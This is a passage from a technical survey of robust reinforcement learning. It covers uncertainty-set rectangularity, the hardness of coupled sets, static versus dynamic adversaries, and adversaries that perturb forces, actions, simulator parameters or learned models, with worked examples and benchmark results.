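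Counts of states are meaningless in continuous state spaces, but Wang, Si and colleagues obtain convergence rates by assuming that the equation of motion is known and only the noise distribution must be learned. Each observed noise value then gives information about every state. For Wasserstein sets, the error in the robust value function shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ observations. For the divergence sets they study, the error shrinks at that rate at best, and more slowly for some divergences.

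All these results measure sample size in draws from the nominal kernel and take the radius as given. They also assume that the algorithm solves the adversary's problem exactly for the estimated kernel. A neural-network adversary may solve it only approximately, which can add an error that more samples won't remove. With a KL set, too few samples can also make the worst case look milder than it is. After 20 draws from the three-state example, there is a 12% chance that the state worth 0 has never appeared. The estimated kernel then gives that state a probability of zero, so the KL adversary can't give it any probability either, and the computed worst case can't fall below 6.

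## Deciding how far the changes may vary across states, actions and time

A radius limits the change to one next-state distribution. An uncertainty set for the whole task also needs a rule for combining those changes, which determines whether the adversary can pick the worst distribution independently for each state and action, and whether it can pick again at the next step. For the pendulum, which has one fixed mass, the adversary should not be able to do either. Most of the theory allows both to keep the worst case computable, but the resulting robust value may be far too low.

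### From separate choices to shared causes

An sa-rectangular uncertainty set contains every combination of the distributions open to the adversary in the separate state-action pairs, $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}.$$

The adversary can then make the bob heavy when the pendulum hangs still and the motor pushes hard, and light when the pendulum hangs still and the motor is off. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary instead picks a whole list of distributions for each state, one per action, from a set $\mathcal{P}_s$. Only the lists are independent of each other:

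$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}.$$

For the pendulum, this allows the mass to vary with angle and velocity, but not with the torque the controller applies. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but some s-rectangular sets are not sa-rectangular.

*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) shows why the difference matters with an inventory example. A shop's stock tomorrow depends on its stock today, its order and a random demand. It is natural to let the adversary change the distribution of demand according to the stock level but not the order, which gives an s-rectangular set. With an sa-rectangular set, the adversary could make demand collapse whenever the shop orders a lot and surge whenever it orders little.

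An r-rectangular set ties different states together through $r$ shared factors:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\phi_i(s,a)\,w_i(s'),\qquad w_i\in\mathcal{W}_i .$$

The weights $\phi_i(s,a)$ are known, non-negative and sum to one. The adversary picks the factors $w_i$, which are distributions over next states, each from its own set $\mathcal{W}_i$. In a model of patients' health, one factor could describe where patients end up after a good response to treatment, and another where they end up after a bad one. The weights would then be the known probabilities of each response for every condition and drug. If the adversary worsens the outcome of a bad response, it does so for all patients. With one factor for every state-action pair, the definition reduces to an sa-rectangular set.

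Shared factors don't suit the pendulum either, because a few shared next-state distributions can't describe how its next state depends on its present angle and velocity. A pendulum with one unknown mass needs a general coupled set, where the adversary's choice in one state may restrict its choice in any other.

### Why separate choices allow a backward calculation

Suppose the controller has to complete a swing-up and then a catch, and earns a reward of 1 only if both succeed. With a 3 kg bob, the swing-up succeeds with probability 0.5 and the catch with probability 0.9. With a 1 kg bob, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5.

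Dynamic programming works backwards from the last stage, the catch. The worst mass there is 1 kg, which gives a value of 0.5. For the swing-up, the worst mass is 3 kg, and multiplying by the value of the catch gives $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. This step is valid only if the adversary can combine a heavy swing-up with a light catch. A rectangular set allows this, so the robust value is 0.25. If the bob must have the same mass in both stages, either mass gives a robust value of $0.5\times0.9=0.45$.

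Lowering the value of a later state never raises the value of an earlier one. An adversary that can choose separately at each state can therefore minimise the values of all states with a single kernel. Coupling the choices creates conflicts between states. For example, the mass that does the most harm during the swing-up does the least during the catch, and the stored value of 0.5 does not identify the mass that produced it.

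Coupling also affects which policy is best. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the same unknown probability governs the transitions out of two states, and the adversary wants it to be 1 in one state and 0 in the other. If the episode always starts in the second state, the agent should always take the first of its two actions there. If the episode is equally likely to start in either state, the agent should take each action half the time in the second state. The best behaviour in a state therefore depends on the probabilities of the starting states, and a Bellman equation can't express that dependence.

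### How hard the coupled problem is

For a single unknown mass, the worst case of a fixed policy is easy to estimate by simulating the policy at a hundred masses and taking the lowest return, but the number of simulations grows quickly with more parameters. With ten values per parameter, three parameters require 1,000 simulations and ten parameters require ten billion. If every transition probability is unknown and joint constraints tie them together, there are far more dimensions. The NP-hardness result for general convex sets concerns problems of this kind. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that even approximating the robust value is NP-hard.

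Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a policy is NP-hard for r-rectangular sets, which use shared factors, even with a single factor chosen from a convex polytope. This contradicts the original papers on these sets, which claimed that both evaluating a policy and finding the best one are tractable. Kitamura and colleagues still list r-rectangular sets among those that dynamic programming can handle.

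The proof, which OpenAI's ChatGPT found, encodes the clique problem: does a given network contain $k$ nodes that are all linked to each other? Each node is a state, and there is one extra state for the start. From every state, the next node comes from the same distribution $w$, which the adversary picks. The agent has no choices to make. It earns 1 for a move between two nodes without a link, or for staying at the same node, and 0 for a move along a link. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the return is

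$$1-\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,w_i\,w_j ,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 otherwise. The adversary does best by spreading $w$ evenly over the largest group of mutually linked nodes. If that group has $\omega$ nodes, two successive draws coincide with probability $1/\omega$, and this is the return. Deciding whether the robust value is at most $1/k$ therefore answers the clique question.

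The two positions differ in one assumption about rewards. In the clique construction the reward depends on the next state, while Kitamura and colleagues use a cost $c(s,a)$ that depends only on the current state and action. With rewards of that form, the adversary wants each factor to minimise

$$\sum_{s'}w_i(s')\,v(s'),$$

which is the same sum for every state and action. One choice of $w_i$ is worst everywhere, so no conflict arises. If the reward depends on the next state, the sum becomes $\sum_{s'}w_i(s')[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')]$. This sum differs between state-action pairs, and a factor that does great harm at one pair may do little at another. In an ordinary MDP the distinction is harmless, because one can replace $r(s,a,s')$ by its average over next states. Here the average itself depends on the kernel that the adversary picks.

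In the tractable case, where the uncertainty set is r-rectangular, making the adversary share factors doesn't always reduce pessimism. Grand-Clément proves that, when rewards don't depend on the next state, a stationary policy (one that looks only at the current state) has the same robust value over an r-rectangular set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it. Under that condition, the adversary is exactly as strong with shared factors as it would be if it chose separately for each state and action from the same distributions.

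Finding a robust policy can be hard even when evaluating one is trivial. If the uncertainty set is a short list of kernels, evaluating a policy only requires computing its return under each kernel and taking the lowest. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal policy for a finite set can be NP-hard. Their result corrects earlier papers, including one by Kitamura, that claimed projected subgradient descent always reaches the best policy. This method repeatedly makes a small change to the policy to improve its return under the current worst kernel.

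The counterexample has three states, two actions and two kernels. Always taking the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, compared with 0.1 for always taking the first. Every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so a learner that starts there and takes small enough steps stays nearby. A perfect adversary therefore doesn't ensure that training finds the most robust policy. For sa-rectangular sets, and for r-rectangular sets with costs $c(s,a)$, descent reaches the optimum if every state has some chance of being the starting state. Whether it also does so for s-rectangular sets is an open question.

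### A single budget for the whole kernel

One coupled set has a simple enough shape to allow progress. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes*, limit the total change across all entries of the kernel:

$$\lVert P-P_0\rVert_p\le\beta .$$

The adversary divides one budget among all state-action pairs. Once it has assigned an amount $b(s,a)$ to each pair, with $\lVert b\rVert_p\le\beta$, the remaining problem is sa-rectangular. The coupled set is the union of these sa-rectangular sets over every division of the budget.

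The rank-one form of the worst-case kernel carries over from separate norm balls. Here it is $P_0-b\,u^{\top}$, where the entries of $u$ sum to zero and its norm is at most one. Substituting this into the return gives

$$\min_{P}R(\pi,P)=R(\pi,P_0)-\gamma\,\max_{b,\,u}\ \frac{\langle u,v\rangle\,\langle d,b\rangle}{1+\gamma\,\langle u,v_b\rangle}.$$

Here $v$ is the policy's nominal value function, $d(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, and $v_b$ is the value function the policy would have if $b$ were the reward. All three are computed from the nominal kernel, so one can search over two vectors instead of over kernels.

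When $\beta$ is small, the denominator in the formula is close to 1, so the adversary maximises $\langle d,b\rangle$ by giving the most budget to the state-action pairs the policy visits most often. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the best $b$ is proportional to $d$. The smallest sa-rectangular set that contains the ball would give every pair the full budget $\beta$. If the policy visits 100 pairs equally often, the loss under the shared budget is about $1/\sqrt{100}$, or a tenth, of the loss under the rectangular set.

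Kumar and colleagues argue against rectangular sets because the ball fills only a small share of the volume of its rectangular enclosure, and that share shrinks exponentially with the number of state-action pairs. Comparing volumes exaggerates the difference, since the adversary uses only one kernel from each set, and the loss in this example shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs.

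They also explain that the hardness proof doesn't apply here because it needs an uncertainty set built from many linear constraints, which a single norm limit can't reproduce. This doesn't prove that the problem is easy, and the maximisation over $b$ and $u$ is still not convex because the two vectors are multiplied together. The method also assumes that $\beta$ is small enough for every kernel in the ball to have valid probabilities. If any nominal probability is zero, no positive $\beta$ meets this condition, so the assumption rules out deterministic simulators such as the pendulum's.

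### Whether the kernel may change during the episode

A static adversary picks one kernel and keeps it, while a dynamic one may pick again at every step. Wang and colleagues give an example in which this difference determines whether the agent can learn anything. Each of two actions takes the agent from a start state to either a good state, with reward 1, or a bad state, with reward −1, and the agent then returns to the start. The uncertainty set contains two kernels. Under one, the first action leads to the good state and the second to the bad state; the other kernel swaps them.

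Against a static adversary, the agent chooses its first action at random. If it reaches the good state, it repeats that action for ever, and if it reaches the bad state, it switches for ever. The expected first reward is 0 and every later reward is 1, so the return is $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma^2)$, or 3.84 for $\gamma=0.9$. The robust Bellman equation gives a value of 0, because it assumes that the agent faces the same uncertainty at every visit. The same arithmetic gives the value of the game under other rules:

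| What the adversary may do | Best worst-case return for $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent knows the kernel | 4.74 |
| Pick one of the two kernels for the whole episode | 3.84 |
| Pick again at each visit, before the agent's action | 0 |
| Pick again at each visit, after seeing the agent's action | −4.74 |

The radius plays no part in these differences. All four values come from the same two kernels.

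The agent's advantage disappears if the static adversary may also commit to a mixture of the two kernels. The adversary then picks the even mixture, under which both actions lead to either outcome with equal probability, so past outcomes don't help the agent choose. Wang and colleagues examine 36 combinations of rectangularity, convexity, randomisation and memory. The robust Bellman equation gives the right value in every combination where the set is sa-rectangular, or where the set is convex and s-rectangular and the agent may randomise.

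If the s-rectangular set isn't convex, the equation can fail when the adversary is static and the agent uses either its history or the time. In one example, an agent that uses only the time takes its first action at the start and its second action one step later. Under one of the two kernels, the first action always moves the agent to another state. If the agent hasn't moved after one step, the other kernel must apply, and the second action is the right one. This policy guarantees a return of 1.2, while the equation gives 1. For agents that can't randomise, the equation can fail whenever the agent remembers more than the adversary does, even for a convex set.

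A dynamic adversary often gains nothing over a static one when the policy is stationary. A stationary policy ignores history, so an adversary that sees the current state faces an ordinary MDP, where some fixed rule is optimal, and a fixed rule for the adversary is a static kernel. Grand-Clément identifies the set this kernel comes from. If the adversary chooses after seeing the state and the action, its worst case equals the static worst case over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing the original set. If it sees only the state, the same is true with the smallest s-rectangular set. Allowing the pendulum's mass to change at every step therefore has the same effect as making the set rectangular.

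Static and dynamic adversaries can find different worst cases if the set is coupled and the adversary has to pick a kernel before it sees the current state. Grand-Clément illustrates this with two states, A and B, and a reward of 1 for each step on which the state stays the same. One kernel always leads to A and the other to B, and the adversary may mix them. For $\gamma=0.9$, a static adversary does best with a mixture that leads to A about 47% of the time, which leaves a return of 4.99 out of a possible 10. A dynamic adversary alternates between the two kernels, so the state changes at every step and the return is 0.

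If the environment draws a new transition kernel independently at each step, the expected return depends only on the average kernel. For example, an agent controlling a pendulum whose mass is redrawn at every 0.02-second step in effect faces a single averaged environment. If the mass is instead drawn once per episode, it stays constant long enough for the agent to infer it from the pendulum's motion.

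Wang and colleagues base the choice of adversary on what the engineer believes about the real system. A static adversary is suitable if that system is an MDP with the same states and actions as the simulator but unknown transition probabilities. If hidden variables influence the system, its behaviour will seem to depend on the past, and an adversary with memory represents it better. For the static case, they also propose a policy that first explores and then exploits what it has learned. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the policy's average loss per step relative to the best possible policy goes to zero, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other under every kernel in the set.

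### Who moves first

The last two rows of the table above differ only in the order of moves within a step. With an s-rectangular set, the adversary moves first and has to guess the action, so the agent can protect itself by randomising. Randomising doesn't help with an sa-rectangular set, because the adversary sees the action before it moves.

Order can also matter over the whole episode, where the agent commits to its policy first. If the adversary in the two-kernel example had to announce its kernel first, the agent would earn 4.74. Wang and colleagues prove that if swapping the maximum and the minimum leaves the solution of the robust Bellman equation unchanged, then neither the order nor either player's memory matters in the full problem. Then a best policy and a worst kernel exist that are optimal against each other, so neither player would gain from seeing the other's choice first.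 When the infimum isn't attained, the same holds up to an arbitrarily small error.

The swap always works for sa-rectangular sets. It also works for s-rectangular sets if the agent can randomise and each $\mathcal{P}_s$ is convex. It fails in the two-kernel example because the adversary can't mix the two kernels.

### Limits on the number and speed of changes

In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which Grand-Clément describes, the adversary may depart from the nominal kernel at most $k$ times in an episode. This limit falls between a kernel that never changes and one that changes freely at every step. Suppose a task has ten stages, and the agent passes each with probability 0.9 under the nominal kernel and 0.5 under attack. The agent completes the task with probability 0.35 without an adversary, 0.11 if the adversary attacks two stages, and 0.001 if it attacks all ten.

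A limit on the total number of attacks links the adversary's choices over time, since each attack leaves fewer for later. Dynamic programming still works if the state includes a count of the attacks so far. A more general condition, $k$-rectangularity, requires that the adversary's past choices can leave at most $k$ different sets of options for the future. Adding the current set to the state multiplies the number of states by at most $k$. Both models assume that the agent knows what the adversary has done. Grand-Clément questions this assumption, because an agent that sees only states usually can't tell which kernel produced a given transition.

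The speed of change can be limited in the same way. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, describe the simulator by a vector of parameters $\psi$, such as the pendulum's mass and rod length, and require that

$$\lVert\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\rVert\le L .$$

Limiting how much a parameter can change per step is meant to model gradual changes, such as wear that makes a rod lighter or longer, or traffic that builds up across a town. If a parameter scale from 0 to 1 covers masses from 1 to 3 kg, a limit of $L=0.001$ lets the mass change by up to 2 grams per step.

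At each step the adversary picks a change $b$ of size at most $L$. The value function depends on both the physical state and the current parameters:

$$v(s,\psi)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s,\psi)}\ \min_{\lVert b\rVert\le L}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s',\psi+b)\big],$$

where $s'$ follows the kernel with parameters $\psi+b$. Repeated application of this equation converges, but the resulting policy has to know $\psi$. Zouitine and colleagues therefore test three kinds of agent. Oracle-TC reads the true parameters. Stacked-TC reads the previous state and action as well as the current state, from which it may be able to infer the parameters. Vanilla TC, or simply TC, reads only the current state.

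The convergence result doesn't cover the two agents that can't see $\psi$. For them, the paper offers a bound on how much the robust objective can change in one step:

$$L'=\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}L_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}L_r ,$$

where $L_P$ limits the change in the kernel, in $\ell_1$ distance, and $L_r$ the change in the reward. For $\gamma=0.99$, $L_P=0.001$ and an unchanging reward, $L'$ is 9.9. Returns lie between 0 and 100 in this setting, so the bound gives no information after about ten steps. For a deterministic simulator it gives none at all, because $L_P$ can then be 2 for even the smallest change of mass.

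The experiments are stronger evidence. They use five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker), each with three uncertain parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. Zouitine and colleagues added the speed limit to two existing methods, Pinto and colleagues' RARL and M2TD3. M2TD3 builds on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and trains an agent against the worst simulator parameters. They trained every agent for five million steps and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

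For the main test, they trained a new adversary against each finished agent for another five million steps, with $L=0.001$. They rescaled the scores for each robot so that TD3 trained without any variation scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. A score of 2.9 therefore means 2.9 times M2TD3's improvement over TD3, not 2.9 times its return. In a separate test, they ran five episodes at each of 1,000 parameter combinations on a grid, keeping the parameters fixed during each episode. The table gives the averages over the five robots.

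| Training method | Slowly changing parameters, worst case | Fixed parameters, worst case | Fixed parameters, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-TC-M2TD3 | 3.07 ± 0.81 | 0.39 ± 0.97 | 3.12 ± 0.45 |
| TC-M2TD3 | 2.90 ± 0.40 | 1.02 ± 0.68 | 2.91 ± 0.73 |
| Oracle-TC-RARL | 2.54 ± 0.74 | 0.86 ± 0.50 | 2.66 ± 0.77 |
| Stacked-TC-M2TD3 | 2.10 ± 0.55 | 0.58 ± 0.85 | 2.23 ± 0.63 |
| Stacked-TC-RARL | 1.78 ± 0.27 | 0.92 ± 0.84 | 1.81 ± 0.73 |
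| Domain randomisation | 1.47 ± 0.54 | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| TC-RARL | 1.46 ± 0.60 | 0.92 ± 1.29 | 1.53 ± 0.64 |
| M2TD3 that sees the parameters | 1.39 ± 0.31 | 1.31 ± 1.01 | 1.40 ± 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 0.58 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.63 | 0.00 ± 0.60 | 0.00 ± 0.68 |
| RARL | −0.08 ± 0.37 | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| RARL that sees the parameters | −0.86 ± 0.47 | −0.25 ± 0.58 | −1.04 ± 0.86 |

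TC-M2TD3 clearly beat M2TD3 and domain randomisation when the parameters changed slowly. M2TD3 and RARL, which had trained against parameters that could jump at every step, both did worse than domain randomisation. This supports the criticism that an adversary with too much freedom produces overly cautious agents. The oracle version of TC-M2TD3, which has access to the true parameters, scored 3.07, compared with 2.90 for the version without access, a difference well within the error bars. The Stacked version scored lower than both.

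The size of the advantage depends heavily on the robot. On Hopper, TC-M2TD3 scored 5.16 ± 0.20 and domain randomisation scored 2.28 ± 0.42, but on Ant, TC-M2TD3 scored 1.52 ± 0.20 and domain randomisation scored 1.58 ± 0.20. The test favours the time-constrained agents because they had trained with the same limit of 0.001. They also outperformed the standard agents in another test, where the parameters moved at random with a limit 100 times larger.

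The slow adversary may not have been a severe test. At $L=0.001$, a parameter needs at least 1,000 steps to cross its range, and 1,000 steps is the usual maximum length of an episode in these tasks. The worst-case scores under slow change also nearly match the average scores with fixed parameters: 2.90 and 2.91 for TC-M2TD3, 1.78 and 1.81 for Stacked-TC-RARL, and 1.39 and 1.40 for the M2TD3 agent that sees the parameters. The scores are rescaled differently in the two tests, so the raw returns may differ. Still, the pattern suggests that the adversary seldom got far from its starting point and that the test mostly measured average performance. Zouitine and colleagues checked that their adversaries' training had converged, so poor training is a less likely explanation.

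When the parameters are fixed, TC-M2TD3 loses its worst-case advantage. It scored 1.02 ± 0.68 overall, against 1.00 ± 1.01 for M2TD3, but the results went in opposite directions on different robots. On HalfCheetah, TC-M2TD3 scored 1.49 ± 0.23 against 1.00 ± 0.16. On Ant, it scored −0.06 ± 0.08 against 1.00 ± 0.27, so at the worst combination of parameters it was no better than an agent with no robust training. This is the relevant test if the real uncertainty is a constant that the engineer doesn't know, like the pendulum's mass. An adversary that can only change the parameters gradually from an ordinary starting point may never reach the value that does the most harm.

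## Choosing what the adversary alters: forces, actions, simulator parameters or a learned model

A radius limits how large a change may be, and rectangularity and timing limit how it may vary. A learned adversary also needs something to change. It outputs a vector $w$, such as a push, a torque or a mass, and the simulator uses $w$ to compute the next state. If the adversary draws $w$ from a rule $\nu(w\mid s)$, the agent faces the kernel

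$$P_\nu(s'\mid s,a)=\int \nu(w\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,w)\,dw ,$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a,w)$ is the simulator's response to the action $a$ and the output $w$. The adversary can produce only kernels of this form. If none of them is as harmful as the true worst-case kernel, a restriction gap exists before training starts.

### Forces on the body

The adversary in RARL, the 2017 method of Pinto and colleagues, applies forces to parts of the body that the designer picks. It applies two-dimensional forces to the hopper's foot and to the torso and both feet of the half-cheetah, a planar two-legged runner. On an inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a cart, it pushes the pole while the agent pushes the cart.

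Both networks read the state and act at the same moment. The adversary's parameters $\phi$ follow the gradient that lowers the agent's return:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\lambda\,\nabla_\phi R(\pi,P_{\nu_\phi}).$$

Training alternates between improving the agent for some iterations against a fixed adversary and then improving the adversary against a fixed agent. The agent and adversary are each a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training took 500 iterations on most tasks.

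The adversary learned pushes that made mechanical sense. When the cart was still and the pole was tilted, the adversary increased the tilt. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more to keep the pole from falling. It held the hopper's body back in mid-air and pushed it upward on the ground, which reduced the foot's grip.

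Pinto and colleagues then tested the agents at masses and friction coefficients not used in training. RARL agents kept more of their reward than agents trained without an adversary, and did better at most combinations of mass and friction. The tests show that training against pushes carries over to other changes, though they don't show that pushes can reproduce those changes.

Over one short time step $\Delta t$, a force $w$ on the foot changes the velocities by

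$$\Delta\dot q = M(q)^{-1}J(q)^{\top}w\,\Delta t ,$$

where $q$ is the robot's pose, $M$ its mass matrix and $J$ the matrix that converts joint velocities into the velocity of the foot. The hopper's state has 11 numbers and the force has two, so at any moment the adversary can shift the next state in only two directions. A slippery floor lies roughly within its reach, because lost grip is itself a missing force on the foot. A heavier torso changes the motion of the whole body, and two forces on the foot can't in general reproduce that.

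To imitate a heavier pendulum, the adversary also has to predict the controller's torque $T$, because the disturbance it must apply contains the term $-\tfrac23T$. An adversary that sees only the state can work out $T$ if the controller is deterministic. Pinto and colleagues' agents randomised their actions, so against them such an adversary can match only the average torque.

### Changed actions

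Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two adversaries that work through the agent's own motors. The first takes over with probability $\alpha$ and chooses the action itself. The kernel becomes

$$P_{\bar\pi}(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_0(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\sum_{a'}\bar\pi(a'\mid s)\,P_0(s'\mid s,a'),$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the adversary's policy. The reward mixes in the same way, because it depends on the action that the motor carries out. The second adversary adds noise. The agent picks $a$, the adversary picks $\bar a$, and the motor executes $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$. Tessler and colleagues compare takeovers to a sudden push and added noise to a constant force, such as extra weight.

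For takeovers with finitely many states, they prove that a simple procedure converges. In each round the agent finds its best reply to the current adversary. The adversary then works out, for each state, the action with the lowest immediate reward plus discounted value, and moves a fraction $\eta$ of its policy towards it:

$$\bar\pi_{k+1}=(1-\eta)\,\bar\pi_k+\eta\,\bar\pi' .$$

Each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium value by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$, which is 0.999 for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.1$. The optimisation gap therefore converges to zero, though the proof doesn't extend to neural networks. An agent facing takeovers always has an optimal deterministic policy, but one facing added noise may have to randomise to keep the adversary from predicting its action.

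*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) describes the takeover set as closely related to total variation sets. A takeover moves at most $\alpha$ of the probability, so every reachable kernel lies within a total variation ball of radius $\alpha$, but the ball also contains many kernels that no takeover can produce. In the earlier example, the risky action leads to next states worth 10, 6 and 0. If the only other action is the safe one worth 7, the worst takeover with $\alpha=0.1$ replaces the risky action with the safe one and lowers the value from 7.8 to 7.72. An adversary that can choose any kernel in the ball lowers it to 6.8. If the engineer thinks every kernel in the ball is possible, the restriction gap for this one step is 0.92.

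Added noise with $\alpha=\tfrac13$ can imitate a pendulum with triple the mass. If the agent commands torque $T$ and the adversary chooses $\bar a=-T$, the motor delivers $\tfrac23T-\tfrac13T=\tfrac13T$. Apart from a tiny difference in friction, cutting the torque to a third has the same effect on the motion as tripling the mass.

Tessler and colleagues found that their agents coped with sudden disturbances and changed masses in simulated robots, and also did better with no disturbance. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found that training against a single adversary that adds its output to the agent's action did not consistently improve robustness, and that newly trained adversaries could still exploit the agent. Drawing one of several adversaries for each episode worked better. They used the hopper, the half-cheetah and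 a four-legged robot called Ant, with ten training runs per method. Their validation tasks scaled the hopper's mass and friction by 0.7 to 1.3, and the other two robots' mass by 0.5 to 1.5 and friction by 0.1 to 0.9. They then tested the agents on eight further combinations.

### Why a bounded action disturbance misses a change of mass

Vinitsky and colleagues remark that an adversary acting through the agent's actions can represent only a restricted class of systems, which may not match the systems that the agent will meet. They count large changes of mass and friction among those out of reach. A linear system shows why. Let the nominal system be $\dot x=Ax+Bu$ and the real one $\dot x=A'x+B'u$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the action. A disturbance $w$ added to the action reproduces the real system only if

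$$Bw=(A'-A)\,x+(B'-B)\,u .$$

This can fail because the right-hand side points in a direction the motors can't push, or because the required $w$ is too large, which can happen even with one motor and one direction of motion.

Take a cart of mass $m$ with velocity $v$, a motor force $u$ of at most 5 N, and drag of 0.5 N for every metre per second:

$$m\dot v=u-0.5\,v .$$

The simulator assumes 1 kg and the real cart weighs 2 kg. To imitate the heavier cart, the adversary must add

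$$w=-\tfrac12\,(u-0.5\,v)=0.25\,v-0.5\,u .$$

The force the adversary needs grows with speed. With a limit of 1 N, it can imitate a coasting cart only up to 4 m/s. When the cart brakes with full force at 10 m/s, its top speed, the adversary would need 5 N.

Suppose the agent must stop from 10 m/s and applies the full braking force. The nominal cart stops after 6.1 m. The most harmful disturbance within the limit, a constant push of 1 N, lengthens this to 7.0 m, while the 2 kg cart needs 12.3 m. Even a perfectly trained adversary limited to such pushes would therefore add less than a sixth of the distance that the change in mass adds.

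Raising the limit to 5 N would cover the heavier cart, but the adversary could then cancel the motor completely and stop the agent from ever moving the cart. Even at the original limit, the disturbance can produce motion that no change of mass can. A 2 kg cart coasting from 10 m/s slows towards a standstill within 40 m, while a steady push of 1 N keeps a cart rolling at 2 m/s forever. The same limit can therefore leave the action adversary too weak for one task and too strong for another.

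Vinitsky and colleagues add that a deterministic adversary always does the same thing in the same state. For example, the limit on the adversary may allow strong wind from either the north or the south against a robot walking east. A robot trained against a single adversary practises against only one of these winds. It learns to lean into that wind and may fall over when the wind turns or stops.

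### Simulator parameters

An adversary that sets the mass directly avoids the problem with the cart. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M2TD3 for this purpose. Its adversary is a vector $\hat\omega$ of one to three numbers, such as a mass and a friction coefficient, rather than a network. The simulator keeps these numbers fixed throughout each episode.

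The method trains a critic $Q(s,a,\omega)$, a network that estimates the return after action $a$ in state $s$ if the parameters are $\omega$. The adversary moves its vector in the direction that lowers the critic's average estimate over $M$ stored states:

$$\hat\omega\leftarrow\hat\omega-\lambda\,\nabla_{\hat\omega}\,\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}Q\big(s_i,\pi(s_i),\hat\omega\big).$$

At the same time, the agent updates its policy to raise the estimate. The gradient is computed through the critic, so the simulator doesn't have to be differentiable, but it must accept new parameters between episodes.

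If the engineer's uncertainty is a range of constant parameters, this adversary has no restriction gap, because it can output any point in the range. It can still miss the worst point, because the critic's estimate may have several local minima. If the adversary's parameter vector gets stuck in one of them, the agent trains only for nearby parameters. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidate vectors, updates the one with the lowest estimated return, and redraws those that are too close to another or that rarely have the lowest estimate. On the inverted pendulum with an unknown pole mass, the agent's worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

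The stored states introduce another error, because the average above uses states that the agent visited under many different parameters, not those it would visit under $\hat\omega$. Tanabe and colleagues reduce this error by sampling the training parameters closer and closer to the current candidates. They can't sample this narrowly from the start, because finding the worst point requires a critic trained on experience from the whole range.

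Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3 on 19 simulated robot tasks, training ten agents with each method on each task. To estimate the worst case, they took ten values of each parameter, giving up to 1,000 combinations, ran 30 episodes at each combination and kept the lowest average return. M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation on 13 of the 19 tasks. On one Ant task with two unknown parameters, it scored 4,130 against 1,640. On the half-cheetah task with a narrower parameter range, domain randomisation scored higher, with 6,760 against 5,270. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that worst-case training may simply be less stable than training for the average.

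The same experiments compare static and dynamic adversaries. M3DDPG, a rival method, assumes the worst parameters anew at every step. When Tanabe and colleagues ran their own method with the same underlying learning algorithm, it had a higher worst-case return than M3DDPG on 17 of the 19 tasks. They attribute this to M3DDPG's adversary being stronger than the task required, which made M3DDPG too cautious.

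The M2TD3 paper also tested a variant of RARL whose adversary chose simulator parameters instead of forces. When both methods used the same learning algorithm, the M2TD3 version beat this variant on all 19 tasks. The result is stronger evidence against RARL's alternating training than against using forces, since the adversary applied none.

An adversary that changes simulator parameters always produces transition kernels that obey the simulator's physics, but it can introduce only the errors that someone thought of. It cannot simulate a worn gear or a delayed sensor signal unless the simulator has a parameter for it.

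### The weights of a learned model

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has a fixed set of recorded transitions and no simulator. A common approach is to fit a neural network to these transitions and train the agent inside this learned model. The model is unreliable where it has no data, and the agent learns to exploit its errors. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) makes the model the adversary. The model predicts next states and rewards, and training changes its weights so that the agent does worse.

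The uncertainty set contains all models $\widehat T$ that stay close to the best-fitting model $\widehat T_{\mathrm{MLE}}$ on the recorded data $\mathcal D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\widehat T_{\mathrm{MLE}}(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\widehat T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)^2\Big]\le\xi .$$

This is a single budget for the whole dataset, not a radius for each state-action pair. With 1,000 equally common pairs and $\xi=0.0001$, the adversary may move 0.01 of the probability at every pair, or about 0.32 at only one pair. Pairs that never occur in the data don't enter the average, so the budget doesn't limit how the adversary changes their transitions.

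With parameters $\phi$ for the model, the gradient of the agent's value is

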